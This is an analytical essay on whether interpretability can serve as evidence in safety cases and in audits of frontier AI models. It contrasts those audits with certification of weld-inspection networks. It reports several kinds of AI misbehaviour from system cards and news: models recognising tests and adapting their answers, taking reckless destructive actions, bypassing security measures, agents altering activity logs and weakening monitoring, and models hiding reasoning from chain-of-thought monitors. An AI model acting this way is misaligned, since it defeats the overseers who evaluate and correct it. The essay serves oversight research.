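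*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are very difficult to write and to review effectively. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners about whether anyone can reliably express the confidence a finished case deserves as a probability.

Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli at the University of York make the most direct case for including explanations. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), they construct a safety argument for a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off a ventilator. Several of its claims rest on explanations, and a separate claim rests on measured performance. They conclude that explanations are valuable but not enough to assure safety.

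One way to judge the role of explanations is to remove them from the argument and see which claims lose support. The performance claim is unaffected because it is based on test results. The claim that the model has learned medically sensible relationships becomes harder to support, because clinicians no longer have an account of the model to compare with what they know.

How much that loss matters depends on where the hospital uses the system. If its patients resemble those in the test, the measured performance already applies to them. If they differ, sensible relationships give the developer some reason to expect similar results, though new tests would be better evidence. Either way, the explanation supports the claim only if it is faithful to how the system works.

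An earlier proposal from York takes a similar approach. Ward and Habli's template for arguing that a model is interpretable, as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes it, begins by asking why the project needs interpretability. If the developer cannot answer, no step in the argument depends on interpretability. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) instead proposes adding explanations at every stage of the safety process for health software in England, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release. This could help reviewers find problems, but it could also fill the file with explanations that no claim depends on.

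Engineers can also write a safety case without explanations, though not every certifier would necessarily accept one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents such a case for the learned component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The paper calls explainability particularly important to safety arguments, but the system's models do not explain their outputs.

For a weld network that selects areas for an analyst to review, the same test gives a different answer at each step:

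| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Effect of removing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds enough of the test flaws | Blind trial | None |
| The plant uses the version that passed the trial | Version records | None |
| The network does not rely on a cue found only in the test pieces | Tests with suspected cues removed | The step is weaker if nobody would otherwise have suspected the cue |
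| The trial includes the flaws that are hardest for the network | Physical reasoning and experiments on what the network responds to | The step may fail unless the trial includes many more flaws |
| The analyst recognises the network's false alarms | Trial with analysts | The step is weaker only if explanations helped the analysts |

The fourth step has the most effect on how much testing is needed. One interviewee pointed out that engineers have traditionally relied on a "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that the result of a test on one input holds for a whole class of similar inputs. This assumption failed badly for the network that was trained on saw cuts and missed fatigue cracks.

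An explanation could count as evidence for certification if it reliably showed which inputs a network treats as similar. Some interviewees hoped that concept-based and mechanistic methods would eventually show how a model works in general, but most thought a complete explanation of that kind was unattainable.

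## Interpretability as evidence in audits of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already use early versions of the mechanistic methods that some certification experts are hopeful about. They report results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, and also study the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Auditors therefore have many explanations to consider, but they have to judge them under conditions that weld inspectors do not face.

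### No fixed task or version, and tests a model may recognise

The weld network has one task, and engineers can list the cracks it has to find. Customers use a frontier model to write software, draft contracts, answer medical questions and do work the developer did not foresee. Auditors cannot draw a random sample from uses that nobody has listed, so it is unclear which uses a test result covers.

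New versions also appear quickly. Anthropic published a system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 followed in June and September. The company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A new version appeared every two to three months, whereas a type-examination certificate for a robot camera can last five years.

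The third difference is that a frontier model may detect that it is being tested, whereas a weld network processes a recording from a blind trial in the same way as one from the plant. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

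A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting differently as a result. But a model that behaves well only in tests it recognises will pass 299 of them as easily as one that always behaves well, so more tests of the same kind would not help the auditor tell the two apart.

### What the EU code of practice asks for

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission says affects only a small number of providers of the most advanced models. These providers can comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects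 developers to test frontier models.

A provider that signs the code must set acceptable levels of risk before it releases a model. Its evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, which includes being reproducible. They must also minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out what the model can do. Finally, they must minimise the risk that the model deceives testers, which no inspection standard needs to address for the system under test.

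Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this requirement survived earlier discussions about removing it. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

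The first exemption could suit a developer that releases minor updates every few months. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and two versions with similar scores might differ in how often they recognise a test. TÜV AUSTRIA's rule for inspection systems is stricter, because a retrained network has to be tested again. Under the second exemption, a shortage of evaluators can leave a frontier model without an outside evaluation, whereas a machine that needs a notified body cannot go on sale in the EU until one has examined it.

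The code leaves providers largely free to decide how much to rely on explanations. It lists transparency into a model's written reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. Providers may still have to report on that reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that researchers asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report how well others can monitor this reasoning, and that under the code such a report is filed with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

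### Reading a model's internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the list into features. For activations *x*, it calculates

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d,

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term makes the reconstruction x̂ resemble the original activations. The second keeps most features at zero, so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a name.

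*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic used such features to search records of the model's training. An automatic system flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, including episodes in which the model manipulated others or bypassed security measures. In one case, a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

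The feature's name is the researchers' interpretation. The feature also responds to words such as "dishonest", so it might be just as active when the model summarises a novel about a fraud. If Anthropic calculated the 99th-percentile threshold from the same transcripts it searched, the system would flag about one in a hundred for each feature even if the model had done nothing wrong. The threshold is a good way to choose which transcripts to read, but the number of flags is weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves.

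Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive. A behavioural test can record a destructive action but cannot easily show whether it was a mistake or a knowing violation. This affects the remedy, because a model that already represents an action as wrong may not need more examples of what is wrong.

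*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used internal readouts to measure how often awareness of a test influenced Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

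cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap. If awareness only made the model add a remark that it might be in a test, the audit results would still be useful. If it stopped the model from doing something harmful, they would be too favourable. Researchers could investigate by weakening the internal signal for "this is a test" and checking whether the model's actions change, much as removing a watermark from a picture shows whether an image classifier relied on it.

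### A search for a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditing tools by building a model with a known fault and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do the things it had been taught reward models rate highly, including some that training had never rewarded.

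Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the reward-model errors, so a team could have found important clues without looking inside the network. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team with restricted access was one in four.

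Even if the three successes counted as independent trials, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that such teams find at least 37 per cent of hidden objectives, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. All the teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the exercise did not measure how often auditors would report one in a model without one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models, has applied the same approach to a different fault. In December 2025, it published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Such games can produce an error rate for each method if they include enough models with and without the fault.

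### Written reasoning as evidence

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can read this text for signs of misconduct. It is easier to understand than activations, but like any other explanation, it may leave out what led to the action.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer. These measures do not establish faithfulness, because the model could write a clear and complete derivation that it did not use to reach its answer.

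*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, measures how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. Its score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. In other words, it multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. A single score is convenient for comparing models, but it can hide a difference that matters to an auditor. Suppose two monitors each read 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain misbehaviour:

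| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad transcripts caught | 80% | 95% |
| Share of harmless transcripts cleared | 95% | 80% |
| Score | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Bad transcripts missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 |

An auditor who has enough staff to read 2,000 false alarms would prefer Monitor B, and one with a smaller staff might have to accept Monitor A. As with crack detectors, the auditor needs both error rates to choose between them.

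The conference abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. It describes frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable, and finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. On this evidence, the case for reading a model's reasoning is stronger than the case for most heat maps, because researchers have measured how much it helps monitors.

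Outside auditors may not be able to read a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let customers see, found in May that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic's settings varied by model, and its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. An auditor who sees only a summary has to trust that it includes any evidence of misbehavior in the original.

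### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, warned that models' written reasoning might not remain a usable source of evidence. More reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than human examples, could make the reasoning less readable. Training a model to give answers that look good might also affect its reasoning, because the same weights often produce both. In March 2026, OpenAI still found that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

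By the end of the year the evidence was less favourable. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied two abilities that could weaken monitoring: solving problems without writing down any reasoning, which leaves a monitor nothing to read, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models became better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity after initial training fell, meaning they predicted text more accurately. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

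Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two abilities are imperfect proxies, since a model that could leave out its reasoning may still write it down. But they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. The finding on perplexity is especially hard to act on because predicting text better is a main aim of initial training, so developers cannot simply stop pursuing it to preserve the evidence. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

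*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about six minutes.

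Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Despite the decline, an auditor still has strong grounds to investigate if a model writes that it intends to break a rule, however rarely models write such things. But text that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was a year ago, because the model could have done more of its reasoning without writing it down. Heat maps are also more informative when they show something suspicious than when they don't.

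Training may be able to reverse some of the decline in monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning gives information about its output. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested, each of which had become less monitorable for a different reason. The models were prepared for the experiment, so we don't yet know how well the method works on a frontier model. The reward also measures whether the reasoning predicts the output, rather than whether it includes everything that caused the output.

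### Whether interpretability has decided a release

In several published cases, developers released a model despite unfavourable evidence from its internals or its reasoning. Anthropic released Mythos 5 after its analyses indicated that the model knew some of its actions were transgressive. It released Mythos 5.2 even though the model's awareness of being tested influenced more of its audit transcripts than it had with earlier models.

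OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although its system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind also released Gemini 4 Argon, although, according to 凤凰网, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

Interpretability has therefore had little visible effect on release decisions. Anthropic did raise its assessment of alignment risk in the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, from a "very low" to a "low" risk of catastrophic harm, but it did so because recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A qualification body would similarly revise its assessment after a failed trial.

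System cards may lead readers to underestimate interpretability's influence. Developers usually publish a card only when they release a model, so a model abandoned because of an internal readout might never have one. Findings during training can also lead developers to correct a model long before the release decision. This would match what Fresz and colleagues concluded about explanations in certification.

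Written reasoning has a more formal role at OpenAI, where monitorability is a core part of the company's safety cases, according to Wang and colleagues. If part of a safety case weakens, the developer should add other evidence or claim less. The commentator in *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI uses no other technique that examines a model's internals, but is investing more in a combination of other methods. Until those methods are ready, OpenAI's safety cases depend on a source of evidence that its own researchers expect to get worse.

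Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning is still useful in serious cases. 凤凰网 reports that agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. But these are cases that somebody discovered, and discovery is less likely when the reasoning conceals the attempt.

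### Proofs built from mechanistic explanations

In one line of research, an explanation does support a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies very small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each network reads a short list of numbers and outputs the largest. One way to prove its accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million, and a fifth place would multiply the number of runs by 64.

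An explanation can make the proof shorter. Suppose researchers discover that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. Roughly, a program could then check that in each pair of different numbers, the larger outweighs the smaller by a sufficient margin. There are only 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. The program would also calculate the worst-case error from the parts of the network that the explanation ignores.

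*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) writes this program as *V*(θ, *E*), where θ stands for the network's weights and *E* for the explanation. Its result is a number *b* that satisfies

accuracy(θ) ≥ b.

If the explanation is wrong, the program has to allow for large unexplained effects, so *b* falls, possibly to zero. It does not exceed the network's true accuracy. A misleading heat map can make a bad network look good, but a wrong explanation in a compact proof only reduces what the developer can claim. The value of *b* also measures the quality of the explanation, and the writers of European standards still lack such a measure.

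An examiner could therefore accept such an explanation in place of most of the 16.8 million tests. Nuclear qualification bodies give physical reasoning the same kind of credit, but this explanation has the advantage that a computer can check it.

The networks are far smaller than anything in industrial use, with a single layer and without some of the standard components of a language model. Gross and colleagues could not greatly shorten one part of the proof even for these networks. They identify accumulated errors as the main obstacle. Suppose a proof divides a network into 20 parts, and the unexplained behaviour of each could reduce accuracy by 3 percentage points in the worst case. The worst-case losses add up to 60 points, so the proof guarantees only 40 per cent accuracy with 20 parts and nothing with 40, even if the errors almost never occur together.

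Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That might let the method work on larger networks, but it would produce an estimate rather than a proof. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have also used compact proofs, according to *Evaluating Explanations*.

A proof for a frontier model would also need a definition of the right answer. The right answer is clear when the task is to find the largest number in a list, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmless response, just as nobody can fully specify what a human being looks like to a camera. Even a perfect explanation of the network would not provide that definition.

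### Which inspection practices transfer

Certifiers of inspection systems start by defining how the system will be used. Auditors can do the same for a frontier model if they examine a particular deployment. For example, a power plant operator that uses a model to summarise weld reports can define the reports, the users and the errors that matter, then test the model on a random sample of the reports. An auditor of the model itself, which anyone can use for almost anything, can define only particular risks, such as help with cyberattacks. Such an audit covers only those risks and cannot certify that the model is safe in general.

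Freezing a version is technically easy, because a developer can store the weights and check that they have not changed. But the result soon goes out of date, because a sparse autoencoder is fitted to one network's activations. Researchers may have to train another and label its features for the next version, and an error rate measured with the old autoencoder might no longer apply. A frozen model can also behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools, which changes the defined use but not the model.

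Evaluators can keep test questions secret so that a developer does not train on them by accident. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Anthropic discloses more about this kind of contamination than OpenAI and Google do in the cards it reviewed. But secrecy does not stop a frontier model from recognising an unfamiliar question as part of a test. The evaluator would ideally also hide from the model that it is being tested, whereas a blind trial in a nuclear plant has to hide only the flaws.

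No technical obstacle should prevent audits of frontier models from using criteria set beforehand. The EU code already asks for risk levels before release, but the criteria can be vague in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about a new model and then judges whether it has crossed a threshold, without making clear which results would have led to that judgment. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the resulting decisions, including the tentative view that misalignment risk remains low, but an auditor cannot check a decision against an unwritten criterion. For internal readouts, a developer could state in advance what share of transcripts influenced by test awareness would require further tests.

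Measuring the error rate of an explanation method is possible but takes a lot of work. To show with 95 per cent confidence that auditors find at least 90 per cent of hidden objectives, organisers would have to plant 29 different ones, and the auditors would have to find them all. They would also need models without hidden objectives to measure false alarms. Even then, a planted objective might differ from one that arises by accident, as a saw cut differs from a fatigue crack, so the organisers would need independent reason to believe that a good result applies to accidental objectives too.

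An outsider must also be able to repeat the measurement. Simula notes that some headline results in Anthropic's card depend on internal test frameworks, proprietary methods or large computing budgets, and that this is common across the industry. An auditor who doubts an internal readout needs the weights, the tools and enough computing power to check it.

### Proposals for audit standards

Several proposals from 2026 would give auditors more material to use. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out practices that the institute wants to develop with companies and that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute does not seek to impose requirements, so it would act more like Lloyd's Register publishing guidance on machine learning than like a body that can refuse a certificate.

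*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers a more specific scheme for written reasoning. It describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. Developers would publish an indicator for each condition. If several indicators give a warning, the earliest failed condition in the chain shows where monitoring broke down. An auditor could then distinguish a model that no longer writes down its reasoning from a monitor that is too weak to understand it. A better monitor would help only in the second case.

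Regular disclosure would also reveal gradual change. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties oversight depends on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. An indicator becomes an audit criterion only when someone decides which value is unacceptable and what happens if it is reached. Otherwise, a developer could report a steady decline in every indicator and still comply.

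### Where behavioural tests are weakest

The best argument for relying more on interpretability is that behavioural tests cannot settle whether a model is safe when the model may adapt to them. The experts whom UK AISI interviewed disagreed about how much weight to give alignment honeypots, which are controlled situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. If a dangerous model recognises the situation and behaves well, it passes as often as a safe one, so by Bayes' rule a pass should not change the auditor's opinion. Even a mediocre reading of internal activations would add evidence if it distinguished dangerous models from safe ones better than chance.

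However, a weak method still provides weak evidence even if the alternative is worse. UK AISI concludes that newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the expected losses. Auditors also cannot assume that internal signals will stay readable, because the institute lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that future models may lack.

For now, interpretability is better suited to deciding how much weight a behavioural test deserves than to replacing it. Suppose an audit of 1,000 independent transcripts finds no harmful action. The auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below about 0.3 per cent. If internal readouts link a choice to awareness of being tested in 43 per cent of the transcripts, the auditor could exclude them. The remaining 570 would support a weaker limit of about 0.53 per cent.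 To restore the original claim, the developer would have to supply roughly 430 more transcripts, or about 750 if the same share of the new ones is excluded.

This calculation is reasonable only if the excluded transcripts resemble the rest. They may not, because a model is perhaps most likely to identify a situation as a possible test when it offers an unusual opportunity to do harm. In that case, the 570 transcripts mostly cover harmless situations, and the auditor has learned little about the dangerous ones. To fix this, the evaluators would have to build more realistic versions of the excluded situations and run the test again, since more transcripts of the same kind would have the same gap.
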